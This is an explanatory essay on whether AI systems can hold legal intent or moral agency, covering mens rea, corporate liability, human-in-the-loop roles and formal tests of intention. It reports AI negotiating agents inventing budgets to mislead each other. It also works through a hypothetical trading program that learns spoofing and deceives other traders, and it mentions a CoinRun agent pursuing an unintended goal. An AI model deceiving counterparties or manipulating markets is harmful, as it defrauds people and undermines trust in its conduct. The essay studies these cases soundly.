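# Whether only humans can be intentional moral agents in law, and what a human in the loop is responsible for

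## What the law means by intention, agency and responsibility

Legal responsibility often depends on what somebody intended, knew or decided. The same death can be murder, manslaughter or an accident, depending largely on the state of mind of the person who caused it. Such rules are hard to apply to automated systems, which now refuse loans, quote fares, send tax letters, trade currencies and drive cars, often without anyone having thought about the particular act before it takes effect. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether these systems can have intentions of their own or bear responsibility. Many institutions have a person, called a "human in the loop", work alongside the system, but it is often unclear what that person is responsible for.

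Three questions about an AI system are often confused: whether it acted with intention, whether it can itself be responsible, and which person or company is responsible for what it did. The second question covers both moral responsibility, meaning that people can fairly blame the system, and legal responsibility, meaning that it can owe money or serve a sentence. These questions can be answered separately, as a Canadian dispute shows. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) recounts that in 2022 an Air Canada chatbot told a customer about a discount that the airline then refused to give. Before a civil tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal rejected the argument. The customer could win without anyone deciding whether the chatbot meant to promise anything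 or whether a chatbot can owe a refund.

A dog that attacks seems to act with a purpose, yet nobody prosecutes it. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, discusses *People v. Knoller*, a California case in which two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of an apartment building. Their owner, Marjorie Knoller, had ignored repeated warnings and about thirty earlier incidents. A jury convicted her on every count, including second-degree murder. The appeals were about her state of mind, and the California Supreme Court held that the murder charge required her to have been aware that she was endangering someone's life.

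In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay similarly distinguish status, which covers legal personhood and rights, from attribution, which covers whose intent and whose responsibility a court will find. This area of law relies mainly on attribution, which is any legal rule that treats the act or knowledge of one party, or of a machine, as that of another.

### Guilty minds

A criminal conviction normally requires a wrongful act and *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, drafted the *Model Penal Code* as a template for state legislatures. Its list of guilty states of mind, the best known in the United States, has four levels. Suppose a tenant clearing out a third-floor flat throws a broken chair from the window into the yard, and the chair breaks a neighbour's arm.

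The tenant acted purposely if he saw the neighbour and aimed at her, because hurting her was then his "conscious object". The Code treats "intentionally" as a synonym for "purposely" only. He acted knowingly if he only wanted to get rid of the chair, but the yard was so crowded that he was practically certain to hit someone. He acted recklessly if he knew that people often crossed the yard, saw the danger and threw the chair anyway without looking. The risk has to be substantial and unjustifiable, and ignoring it has to be a gross departure from what a law-abiding person would do. He acted negligently if the danger never occurred to him but should have, and a reasonable person in his place would have been far more careful.

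The cases involve the same chair and the same broken arm, and differ only in the tenant's state of mind. Negligence is the only one of these states that requires no thought about the risk. The Code therefore requires prosecutors to prove at least recklessness where a criminal statute doesn't specify a state of mind. A conviction is possible without a guilty mind only for minor offences, which the Code classes as violations, and for some offences under other statutes.

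The unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields developers from charges that require knowledge, according to Just Security, because a developer who could not predict an output did not know it would happen. Recklessness is a more promising charge because it requires only awareness of a risk, but it is hard to prove against a manufacturer. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives knew of the design flaw and left it in place to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

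### A joke about a farm

Contract law treats the mind quite differently, as American law students usually learn through the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia's *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954). On the Saturday before Christmas 1952, W. O. Lucy walked into A. H. Zehmer's restaurant with a partly filled bottle of whiskey and bet Zehmer that he would not take $50,000 for the 471.6-acre Ferguson farm, which Zehmer had bought for $11,000 more than ten years earlier. After some discussion, Zehmer wrote an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant check. Lucy objected to the word "I", so Zehmer tore it up and wrote a new one with "We", which his wife also signed. Lucy pocketed the paper and offered five dollars to seal the bargain.

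Zehmer said he had been "high as a Georgia pine" and had only wanted to make Lucy admit that he did not have the money. He had whispered to his wife that it was a joke. Lucy, who had heard none of this, got his brother to put up half the price the next day and hired a lawyer on Monday to check the title. When Zehmer refused to sell, Lucy sued.

The trial court sided with Zehmer, but the appeal court reversed and ordered the Zehmers to go through with the sale. The judges doubted the story about the joke, because the two men had discussed terms for about forty minutes, rewritten the document and added a clause about the title. But they held that the sale would be binding even if Zehmer had been joking. A court judges agreement by what a person's words and acts would reasonably convey, and "his undisclosed intention is immaterial". If anything, the whisper damaged the defence, because both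 Zehmers testified that Lucy was not supposed to hear it.

The rule has one exception. If one side knows that the other attaches an unusual meaning to the words, that meaning counts. Lucy would presumably have lost if he had overheard the whisper. So even under this rule, a case can depend on what somebody actually knew, which is awkward when both sides have left the bargaining to software.

Lawyers call this approach objective intent, and Gervais and Nay build a general theory on it. In their view, intent in law has always been a tool for deciding which promises bind, who takes the blame and who carries a risk, rather than a plain report of what someone was thinking. Courts infer it, impute it and sometimes invent it for those purposes. On that view, a court could treat a machine's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without believing that the machine has a mind.

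This describes contract law well, but it seems too strong for criminal law. Jurors have to infer intent from conduct, but they are inferring a state of mind, and the defendant can show that they have inferred wrongly. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the purpose, knowledge or recklessness that the charge requires. A tenant who really believed that the yard was locked and empty can therefore use that belief in his defence, whereas Zehmer could not defend himself by saying that he had been joking. "Legal intent", meaning intention as a court finds it, covers both situations, but it is much closer to a psychological state in criminal law than in contract law.

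### How a company comes to know things

The *Model Penal Code* defines an "act" as a bodily movement, which seems to exclude both software and companies, yet its definition of "person" includes corporations where relevant. A legal person is anything the law allows to have rights and duties, and companies have long qualified. It was harder to explain how a company could have a guilty mind. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that a corporation could not commit a crime, though its members could.

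In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court settled that a corporation can be criminally liable under federal law for what its agents do. Railways had to charge every shipper the published rate, which for sugar travelling from New York to Detroit was mostly 23 cents per hundred pounds. The railroad's traffic managers had agreed to refund five cents of that so that the sugar companies would not ship by water instead. A jury convicted both the company, which was fined $108,000, and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy, who was fined $6,000.

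The trial also shows how jurors find intent. The judge told them they could consider a letter headed "private and confidential", the use of a bank draft where a direct cheque would have done, and the disappearance of a book that recorded the claims. People who hide what they are doing often know it is wrong. All of this evidence was about the men who ran the scheme.

On appeal, the railroad argued that no board of directors could authorise a crime, and that the fine punished innocent shareholders. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It quoted a treatise which reasoned that if a corporation can level mountains and run trains, it can intend to do so. It also reasoned, more practically, that the ban on rebates had proved unenforceable when only individuals faced punishment, because the companies kept the benefit. It held that corporations may be "charged with the knowledge and purposes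 of their agents" who act within their authority, though it accepted that some crimes, by their nature, cannot be committed by a corporation.

The court described this as only a step beyond the well-established civil rule that an employer pays for the harm its staff do in the course of their work, even when they act recklessly or against express orders. Lawyers call that rule *respondeat superior*, "let the superior answer". The employer pays because the employee was doing its business, even if the employer took no part in the wrong.

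Federal prosecutors still work from the same idea. Under the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, the government must show that an employee or other agent acted within the scope of their duties and intended, at least in part, to benefit the corporation. The company need not have profited from the crime, and a policy against the conduct does not necessarily protect it from liability. Chambers' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a practitioners' guide to the British statute, explains that since 29 June 2026 an organisation commits an offence whenever one of its senior managers does so within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. The test used to cover only specified economic crimes but now covers every criminal offence, as Hargreaves (2026) notes in *Section 250*, and good compliance procedures are no defence.

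So a legal person need not be human, but the minds in these cases all are. The Department of Justice states that a corporation "can act only through individuals", and the British statute defines a senior manager as an individual, a word that lawyers normally take to mean a human being. Gervais and Nay describe how some courts go further and add together what several employees knew, so that the company "knows" something no single employee did, but this is still the knowledge of people. If a program had been in Pomeroy's position, the American test would be hard to apply, because half of it depends on what the wrongdoer intended. A prosecutor would have to find the guilty mind somewhere else, most likely in whoever chose, configured or failed to check the program.

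### Three meanings of "agent"

Pomeroy was the railroad's agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the agent, agrees with another, the principal, to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Lawyers and sales representatives are everyday examples. The agent has authority to do whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who is told to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, but not how to send it. If the assistant picks a $150 courier over a $75 one, the boss will probably have to pay.

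Philosophers use "agent" for anything that acts, rather than merely having things happen to it, and they usually tie acting to having intentions. A moral agent is, more narrowly, a being that can act for moral reasons and can fairly be praised or blamed. Programmers use the word differently. In the standard textbook definition, which Desai and Riedl take from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, a rational agent selects whichever action it expects to do best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. A chess program meets this definition, which doesn't require consent, a principal or a duty to anybody.

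Calling a product an "AI agent" does not make it one in law. DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that an agent must be a person who can hold rights and owe duties, and a program is neither a human being nor a company. American statutes on electronic commerce confusingly use the term "electronic agent", but the official commentary to the main one, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, describes such a program as a tool of whoever uses it. DeMott classes it with typewriters and fax machines. Desai and Riedl add that software cannot consent to anything and does not fear being sued, whereas agency law uses the threat of lawsuits to control human agents.

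Whether the law treats a program as a tool or as an agent can affect its user's liability. A principal can sometimes disown what a human agent does. DeMott describes a man who bought scrap railcars with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. He had an email address at a company called Recovery Express, so the seller sued Recovery Express. The seller lost because the court held that an email address does not give its holder authority to bind the company. If Recovery Express's own purchasing software had placed the order, the company could hardly have argued that the software lacked authority, since the tool view treats software as equipment, like a fax machine. The company might have pleaded a mistake under contract law, but the tool view leaves the user of a program with fewer defences than the employer of a person. Gervais and Nay prefer to treat AI systems as "non-personal agents" and to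 apply agency doctrines, among others, to their conduct. Both approaches hold a human or a company liable, but they could well reach different results when a program does something its user never authorised and no outsider had reason to expect.

### In, on and out of the loop

The remaining terms describe people's roles. In a hypothetical case, a woman asks her bank for a $10,000 loan to repair a roof. The bank's software estimates how likely she is to repay and recommends against the loan. Nobody knows that her file contains the debts of another customer with the same name.

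With a human in the loop, the software's result has no effect until a person acts on it. For example, a loan officer sees the software's recommendation and either grants or refuses the loan. She might notice that some of the debts belong to a different address. She might also have four hundred files to clear by the evening and click "refuse" on all of them. She would then be rubber-stamping, which means approving results that she does not assess or cannot in practice change. Both cases count as human in the loop because the term describes the order of events, not how carefully the person reviews the result.

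With a human on the loop, the software refuses the loan by itself and the letter goes out. The officer watches decisions on a screen as the software makes them, and can stop or reverse any of them. She will catch the mistake in time only if she happens to look at that file before the refusal does any harm.

When the human is out of the loop, the software refuses the loan and nobody is watching. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act describes this arrangement when it defines an electronic agent as a program that acts "without review or action by an individual". People at the bank still shaped the result when they bought the software, chose the data and set the score below which applicants fail, perhaps years before this woman applied. Nobody at the bank will look at her file unless she complains.

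A single system can mix these arrangements, for instance by granting small loans on its own and sending every refusal to an officer. The choice of arrangement may make no difference to the applicant, because in each case the bank has turned her down and she would sue the bank. It makes a great deal of difference to the officer. When she is in the loop, her name is on the refusal, and a court or an employer looking for someone who should have noticed the other customer's debts will start with her, whether or not she had time to read the file.

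## Tests for intention in software

If nobody at the bank thought about a refusal before it went out, any intention behind it would have to be in the software. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have proposed tests for such an intention. Most of these tests are based on behaviour, as a jury's judgement is, and leave open whether the software is conscious.

### Predicting a program by its goals

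The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this approach its best-known form in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act to get what it wants. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its moves from the code, but not in the time a game allows. It is much quicker to assume that the program wants to win and can see that its queen is under attack. Dennett thought that if such predictions are reliably right, there is no further fact about whether the thing really has beliefs and desires.

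Gervais and Nay regard the stance as a practical necessity for courts, because a mechanical description of a modern AI system is too unwieldy to use for prediction. They also answer the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer has at most "derived" intentionality, borrowed from the people who designed it. They reply that the law has always accepted borrowed intentions, as when it attributes the intentions of staff to their company. But the staff had intentions of their own, whereas it is hard to say whose intentions a trading program borrows when it teaches itself a strategy that nobody at the bank considered.

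The stance has two other weaknesses as a legal test. It works even on a thermostat, which can be described as "wanting" the room at twenty degrees and "believing" that it is colder. It also doesn't separate what a thing is trying to do from what it merely brings about, a difference on which criminal law often depends. If a chess program beats a seven-year-old and the child cries, an observer might have predicted both outcomes, but only the win looks like the program's aim.

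### Would it have done the same anyway?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) tried to define the difference mathematically in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Their starting idea is that a person intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had the action not affected it. In the paper's example, Louis plants a bomb at a restaurant table to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. Sibella, who is having lunch with Rufus, will die too. Louis would not plant the bomb if it had no effect on Rufus, but he would still plant it if it had no effect on Sibella. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

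This simple version fails if Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and values each death equally. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Under the simple test, he would intend neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if they were going to happen anyway, would remove the reason for acting. For Louis, that set contains both deaths, so he intends both. The set has to be the smallest one because otherwise any by-product, such as a broken table, could be added to it and count as intended.

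Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this definition but found a fault in it. Suppose a program recommends videos and tries to maximise the time people spend watching. Now and then a user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result the program can get, though it can do nothing to bring it about. Under the earlier definition, the program intends people to watch only in the cases where they fall asleep. Ward and colleagues restrict intention to outcomes that the agent believes it can affect. For a single decision and a single outcome, their definition comes down to this:

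EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with *O* fixed at *o*)

Here *a* is the action the agent chose, *b* is an alternative, and EU is expected utility, meaning the average payoff the agent expects. *O* is the outcome in question, and *o* is how it turns out if the agent does *a*. The agent intended the outcome if it preferred *a* to *b* but would have found *b* at least as good had *b* been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In that case, the outcome was its reason for choosing *a*. When several outcomes together make up the reason, the smallest-set rule applies as before.

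Lawyers call this direct intent. Ward and colleagues check their definition against seven requirements that Hal Ashton drew up in 2022 for applying legal intent to algorithms, and it meets six of them. For example, under their definition an agent can intend a result that it thinks is unlikely or one that it fails to achieve, and an agent that intends a goal also intends the steps necessary to reach it.

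Ward and colleagues' definition does not meet one requirement, which concerns side effects. Someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance might even be pleased if the passengers survived. Ashton would still say that he intended their deaths indirectly, or "obliquely", because they were almost certain to follow from what he did want. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, he did not intend them at all. Under the *Model Penal Code*, he killed the passengers knowingly rather than purposely. However, a surgeon who attempts a nearly hopeless operation on a patient who would otherwise certainly die does not intend the death even obliquely, because the purpose of the operation is to prevent it.

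### A trading program with two actions

A program might have to sell 10,000 shares, currently priced at $20.00. If it sells them at that price, its payoff relative to the going price is $0. It can also bluff by posting an order to buy 100,000 shares, which costs $200 in fees. Other traders think a large buyer has arrived, and the price rises by ten cents. The program sells its 10,000 shares for an extra $1,000 and cancels the large order before anyone fills it. Bluffing has the higher payoff, $800 after fees, so the program chooses it.

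The program can also predict that a pension fund buying 30,000 shares from someone else at that moment will overpay by $3,000. The program's payoff does not depend on the fund.

We can test which effects the program intended by guaranteeing them one at a time, so that each would happen even with a plain sale, and checking whether bluffing is still the better choice.

| Effect of the bluff | Payoff from bluffing | Payoff from a plain sale if the effect happens anyway | Result |
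|---|---|---|---|
| Other traders believe in a large buyer | $800 | $1,000 | Intended |
| The price rises by ten cents | $800 | $1,000 | Intended |
| The pension fund overpays by $3,000 | $800 | $0 | Foreseen side effect |

If the price were going to rise anyway, the program could take the extra $1,000 and save the fee. The same applies to the other traders' false belief, because that belief moves the price. Misleading them therefore counts as intended, even though the program was built only to make money. The fund's loss gives the program no reason to do anything. But because the program was certain of that loss, a lawyer could say that it intended the loss obliquely. If it had put the chance of the loss at one in three, the loss would not count as intended, either directly or obliquely.

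The table leaves out the cancelled order. If the alternative is a plain sale, there is no large order to be filled, so by that comparison the program did not intend to keep the order from being filled. If the alternative is instead to post the large order and leave it there, somebody fills it, the price falls back, and the program loses ten cents on each of 100,000 shares. Its payoff is $800 minus $10,000, or −$9,200. With a guarantee that nobody would fill the order, leaving it there would be worth $800, the same as cancelling. By this second comparison, the program did intend to keep the order from being filled.

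The answer therefore depends on which alternative the action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same in their example of a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only intends to impress her if the alternative is a job at the same pay that would please his parents. They accept that people may disagree about the right comparison.

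They may also disagree about what counts as a separate outcome. In a version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it reaches five others. If the model treats being hit and dying as separate outcomes, the person who diverted the trolley intended to hit the man but not to kill him. If it treats them as one outcome, the person intended to kill him. A defence lawyer would prefer the first model. The definition makes arguments about intention more precise, but it doesn't settle who is right about the facts that go into them.

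### Testing without knowing the payoffs

Nobody outside the bank would normally know a trading program's payoffs, and a program built on a neural network may not contain a table of them. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second version of their test that uses only behaviour. The tester arranges for the outcome to happen anyway and watches whether the program changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an ideal agent, one that always finds the best action however its surroundings change and switches actions only when it gains by doing so.

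Their clearest example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the character, the program didn't collect it and kept running to the right-hand end, so it had not been running there to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course. The designers presumably wanted both programs to get the coin, but only the second was trying to. A court that inferred a program's purpose from its designers' purpose would be wrong about the first program.

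Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it gave hints about a long yellow fruit. The hints stopped when the user said "banana" unprompted but continued when the user said "apple", so the model was not just reacting to any mention of fruit.

Another trial was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the researchers added that the user already knew how to make it. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so on a naive reading it had originally intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence helped the model detect what the text was about, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against caution. Ward and colleagues discuss both explanations. With a language model, it is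 hard to guarantee an outcome without also giving the model new information.

The paper acknowledges that its test assumes an agent that adapts reliably and models causes correctly, and that it is unclear how far language models fit that description. It also notes that the behavioural version of the test may find intentions in a very broad range of systems. A thermostat would pass, for example, because it stops heating if the sun warms the room first. Attributing an intention to a thermostat is harmless, but it means that passing the test cannot by itself be a reason to blame anything.

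### Fifty broken servers and a hundred negotiations

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to test whether AI agents behave in ways that lead courts to infer intent in people. In the first, they told an agent to build a working web server that could answer queries from other programs and check users' identities. They sabotaged the work with missing software, file permission errors, conflicts over network ports and a configuration file that became corrupted halfway through. They ran fifty trials, randomly varying the order and severity of the failures.

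The agent did not switch to a different goal in any of the fifty trials. When it gave up, it named the obstacle instead of building something easier. It rarely repeated a failed command unchanged. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of failure occurred together than when the failures were mild. Gervais and Nay think this was because small repairs were hopeless in those trials, so the agent started again with a new design, sometimes in another programming language. In some of the trials they counted as giving up, the agent had still written complete code, which the sabotaged computer could not run.

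In the second experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. One was instructed to keep the cost down, stay flexible and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. They reached agreement every time, typically in under half the rounds allowed, and wrote terms that appeared in neither side's instructions. They also misled each other by opening with extreme demands and inventing budget ceilings and costs.

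Gervais and Nay say that their controlled settings do not represent all AI systems, and that the results do not establish consciousness or moral agency. They do not name the model they tested, and they report few figures. They say that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and first evaluated the results "with minimal human steering". They offer this as more evidence of autonomy, but it also means that an AI system made the first judgement about whether the tested model had stuck to its goal.

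The server experiment seems weak evidence of anything like purpose. Juries infer purpose from persistence because a person who keeps trying could have stopped. Developers train a coding agent to finish its assigned task, and a much simpler program that worked through a list of repairs would also have kept its goal in all fifty trials. The experiment also gave the agent its task, whereas the hard legal cases involve a harmful aim that nobody assigned.

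The invented budgets are closer to that, since nobody told the agents to lie. But an agent that has to play a buyer and has no budget may make one up just to fill out the role. One could apply the counterfactual test by telling the buyer's agent that the seller had already accepted its price and seeing whether it still mentioned the budget. If it stopped, the budget was probably meant to lower the price.

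### Objective standards or attributed intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) think that current AI programs do not have intentions the way humans do, and that this creates a loophole. An American public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a language model invents a list of crimes and attributes them to someone, it makes no sense to ask what the model knew. A company could then escape liability by having a program do what would be unlawful for an employee.

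They would close the loophole in two ways. When a rule requires intention, courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. When a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness in a human, courts should ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. A model that falsely accuses people of crimes would be like a defective product, and its makers would be liable if they were careless in choosing training data, filtering outputs or testing. A person who prompts a model for damaging information about a politician and publishes the result would still be subject to ordinary defamation law, because that person has intentions.

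Ayres and Balkin's main argument concerns the purpose of mental-state requirements. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a case about online threats must prove that the defendant understood how threatening the messages were. Otherwise, people might keep quiet for fear of breaking the law by accident. Ayres and Balkin point out that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. That is true, but the company pays any damages, and a developer facing negligence claims from politicians might well make its model refuse to discuss them. Ayres and Balkin reply that the interests of an audience do not normally change the legal standard. This is a reasonable answer for defamation, but the model's users could still lose access to that discussion.

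Gervais and Nay cite this essay as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that a thing without a mind cannot have intentions and that responsibility must always go back to a human. Their position and the essay's are closer than that label suggests, because both would let a court treat a program as if it had intended something, both make people or companies pay, and neither would make the program a legal person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) also proposes a legal fiction for tracing blame through systems that act independently.

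The real difference is in when a court should attribute an intention. Ayres and Balkin would presume one whenever the consequences were foreseeable. Gervais and Nay would have courts weigh five factors:

- how much the system decides for itself
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is, with finance, healthcare and contact with children as examples

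The same conduct could then count as intentional in a negligence or product case but not in a criminal one. But only the first two factors have much to do with purpose. The other three are reasons for imposing liability, and they would be equally strong if the system had no goal. A judge who added up all five would be finding intent based largely on whether liability was a good idea.

### A crime that requires purpose

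The trading program's bluff is called spoofing. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American financial reform law, defines it as placing an order to buy or sell while intending to cancel it before anyone fills it. The American futures regulator said in 2013 that recklessness is not enough to count as spoofing. Suppose a bank trains a program to make money within certain risk limits, and the program discovers spoofing by itself without anyone at the bank knowing.

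The presumption that Ayres and Balkin propose would catch too many people. Trading programs constantly cancel orders for honest reasons, such as a change in price. Cancellation is a foreseeable result of almost any order, so the presumption would not distinguish a program designed to have its orders filled from one designed to cancel them. Their other proposal, reasonable care, would work better. A regulator could ask whether the bank had tested the program and watched its orders, and could fine it if not. The bank would gain no legal advantage by replacing a human trader with software. But failing to take reasonable care would be a different offence from spoofing. A human trader who was careless, or even reckless, would not be guilty of spoofing, and a court could hardly convict the bank of it for carelessness unless Congress changed the law.

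The program scores well on Gervais and Nay's five factors because it chose its own strategy, it works in finance, and other traders rely on the orders they see. A court could treat its orders as intentional in a civil claim. In criminal law, however, Gervais and Nay refuse to attribute a guilty mind to an AI system, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. They ask instead whether the people who deployed it were reckless, but recklessness is not enough for spoofing.

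They have a better argument in wilful blindness, the rule that deliberately avoiding knowledge counts as having it. Experiments like theirs make it harder for a bank to claim ignorance of what such programs do, and a bank that refused to run obvious tests might count as knowing. But knowing that a program spoofs is not quite the same as intending to cancel an order. Gervais and Nay accept that criminal law is the hardest area for their approach, and suggest new offences of recklessly deploying dangerous systems.

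So under either approach, the bank would not be guilty of spoofing as the statute now defines it. A court could convict the bank by treating the program as the U.S. Supreme Court treated the railroad's traffic managers and attributing the program's purpose to the bank. But the court would have to accept that a program can have the kind of purpose the crime requires, and neither paper goes that far in criminal law.

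The counterfactual test would still be useful to an investigator, because someone has to establish that spoofing took place before anyone can be guilty of it. The investigator could run the program in a simulated market where nobody ever fills its large buy orders. A program whose goal was to buy the shares would gain nothing by posting the orders once it had learned that they never fill. A spoofing program would keep posting them, since they work as long as other traders see them. The test could therefore distinguish between two programs that cancel orders equally often. If the bank saw that its program kept posting the orders in the simulation, and still left the program running, it could no longer plausibly say that the cancelled orders were not part of its plan.

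## Whether a machine can be a moral agent

A program that spoofs on purpose is not necessarily to blame for it. A three-year-old may hide her sister's shoes on purpose, but nobody considers her as responsible as an adult who did the same. She is not yet a moral agent. According to Brey (2014), definitions of the term also tend to mention that other people expect a moral agent to meet moral standards. Nearly everyone agrees that ordinary adults are moral agents, but people disagree about what makes them so and whether software could have that quality too.

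### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set the least demanding conditions for moral agency. They count something as an agent if it is interactive (its state changes in response to a stimulus), autonomous (its state can also change without one) and adaptable (it can alter the rules by which its state changes). An agent is a moral agent if it can do good or evil. Some software meets all of these conditions and is therefore a moral agent on their account, whether or not it has a mind.

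Whether something counts as an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", which is the set of features an observer chooses to look at. For example, a hospital program might decide who gets a scan first. It takes in referrals, reorders the queue overnight, and revises its scoring rule using earlier patients' outcomes. At the level of a nurse who sees only the queue, the program is an agent. An engineer who can read the code sees that the revisions themselves follow a fixed rule, so at her level the program isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent.

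Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on what the observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the hospital's limit for urgent patients is two days and the program leaves one waiting for nine days, the program is evil in this technical sense, regardless of intent. They hold an agent accountable for a harm if it was the source, but responsible only if it also had the right kind of intention. The hospital could therefore identify the program as the source and withdraw it without blaming it.

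Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that moral agency can't be separated from responsibility, because calling something a moral agent already implies that people can fairly praise or blame it. The human immune system, for example, responds to infection, changes without prompting and learns from experience, and in some patients it attacks healthy joints. By the threshold test it would then be evil, which is an odd description of an organ system. Floridi and Sanders would probably accept this result, since they already count animals and organisations as possible moral agents and describe the larger class as a drawback of their approach. But "moral agent" then means little more than a source of good or harm, which leaves open whether such an agent can be blamed.

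*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a 2008 reply, argues against them using their own method, levels of abstraction, to bring out differences between people and computers. It also examines whether a program that rewrites itself could ever free its designer from responsibility. In the hospital, the nurse's view of the program may be a reason not to blame the nurse, but it does not excuse the engineer.

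### Whose intention is it?

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, starts from a stricter account of action with five conditions: the agent has mental states, including an "intending to act"; it does something outwardly; the mental states cause that behaviour; the behaviour has an effect; and the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm. Johnson grants that computers meet all of these except having mental states. Johnson argues that even if a computer's internal states counted as mental, none would be an intending to act, because that comes from freedom.

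In Johnson's example, John and Jack have identical beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun within reach, but only John shoots her. The difference is that John formed an intending to act, and he was free not to.

Johnson doesn't conclude that computers are morally neutral, because a device carries the purposes of the people who designed it and set it going. No one aimed the landmine that kills a child years after a war at that child, but the purposes of its designers and of the soldiers who laid it explain why it was there and exploded. Johnson says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and gets better at it with practice. The program learns as its designer programmed it to. If the designer and user can't predict what it will do, they are taking a risk with other people's property.

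List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, replies that making something does not by itself make someone responsible for what it does. Parents do much to shape their children, but they don't normally answer for what their children do as adults. Programs can also evolve in a simulated environment without anyone designing them. The CoinRun program that ignored the coin is another problem for Johnson, because it pursued a purpose that was not its designers'. Johnson could say, perhaps correctly, that the designers were at fault for training it carelessly, but the program still would not have been carrying their intention.

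The comparison with parents also has limits, because developers train a model towards a specification, test it, and can retrain or delete it if it misbehaves, while parents cannot do this to an adult child. Hakli and Mäkelä similarly argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that robots, as products of engineering, cannot have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires.

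Freedom is the weakest part of Johnson's case. Johnson calls it "somewhat mysterious" even in people, and says we have no way of knowing whether the unpredictability of some computers resembles it. That uncertainty is a reason to doubt that computers can be independent moral agents, but Johnson concludes that they never can be. If human brains follow physical laws as strictly as computers do, the freedom condition might rule out people too.

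### A company as a machine made of people

Companies seem to show that a responsible agent need not be a human being. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defended this view in *Group Agency* (2011). They begin with the social sciences, where researchers explain what firms and states do by treating them as having beliefs and goals. If we can't explain something well without attributing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. They conclude that some organised groups are agents, though a crowd of pedestrians is not.

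List and Pettit have formal results against the view that a company's decisions are just its members' decisions added up. An invented example shows how these results work. A ferry company allows a ship to sail only if the doors are sound, the crew is large enough and the weather is safe. Three directors vote on each condition, and the majority decides.

| | Doors sound? | Crew large enough? | Weather safe? | Should the ship sail? |
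|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ship sails, although every director thinks it should not. If it sinks, one could blame the directors for not objecting, or whoever wrote the voting rule. List accepts that members can be responsible for carrying out a group's decision, authorising it or designing the procedure behind it. But these shares may not add up to the blame a single person would bear for the same act. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987 and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet the courts did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that the law should be able to hold the company itself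 responsible in such cases, as well as any guilty members.

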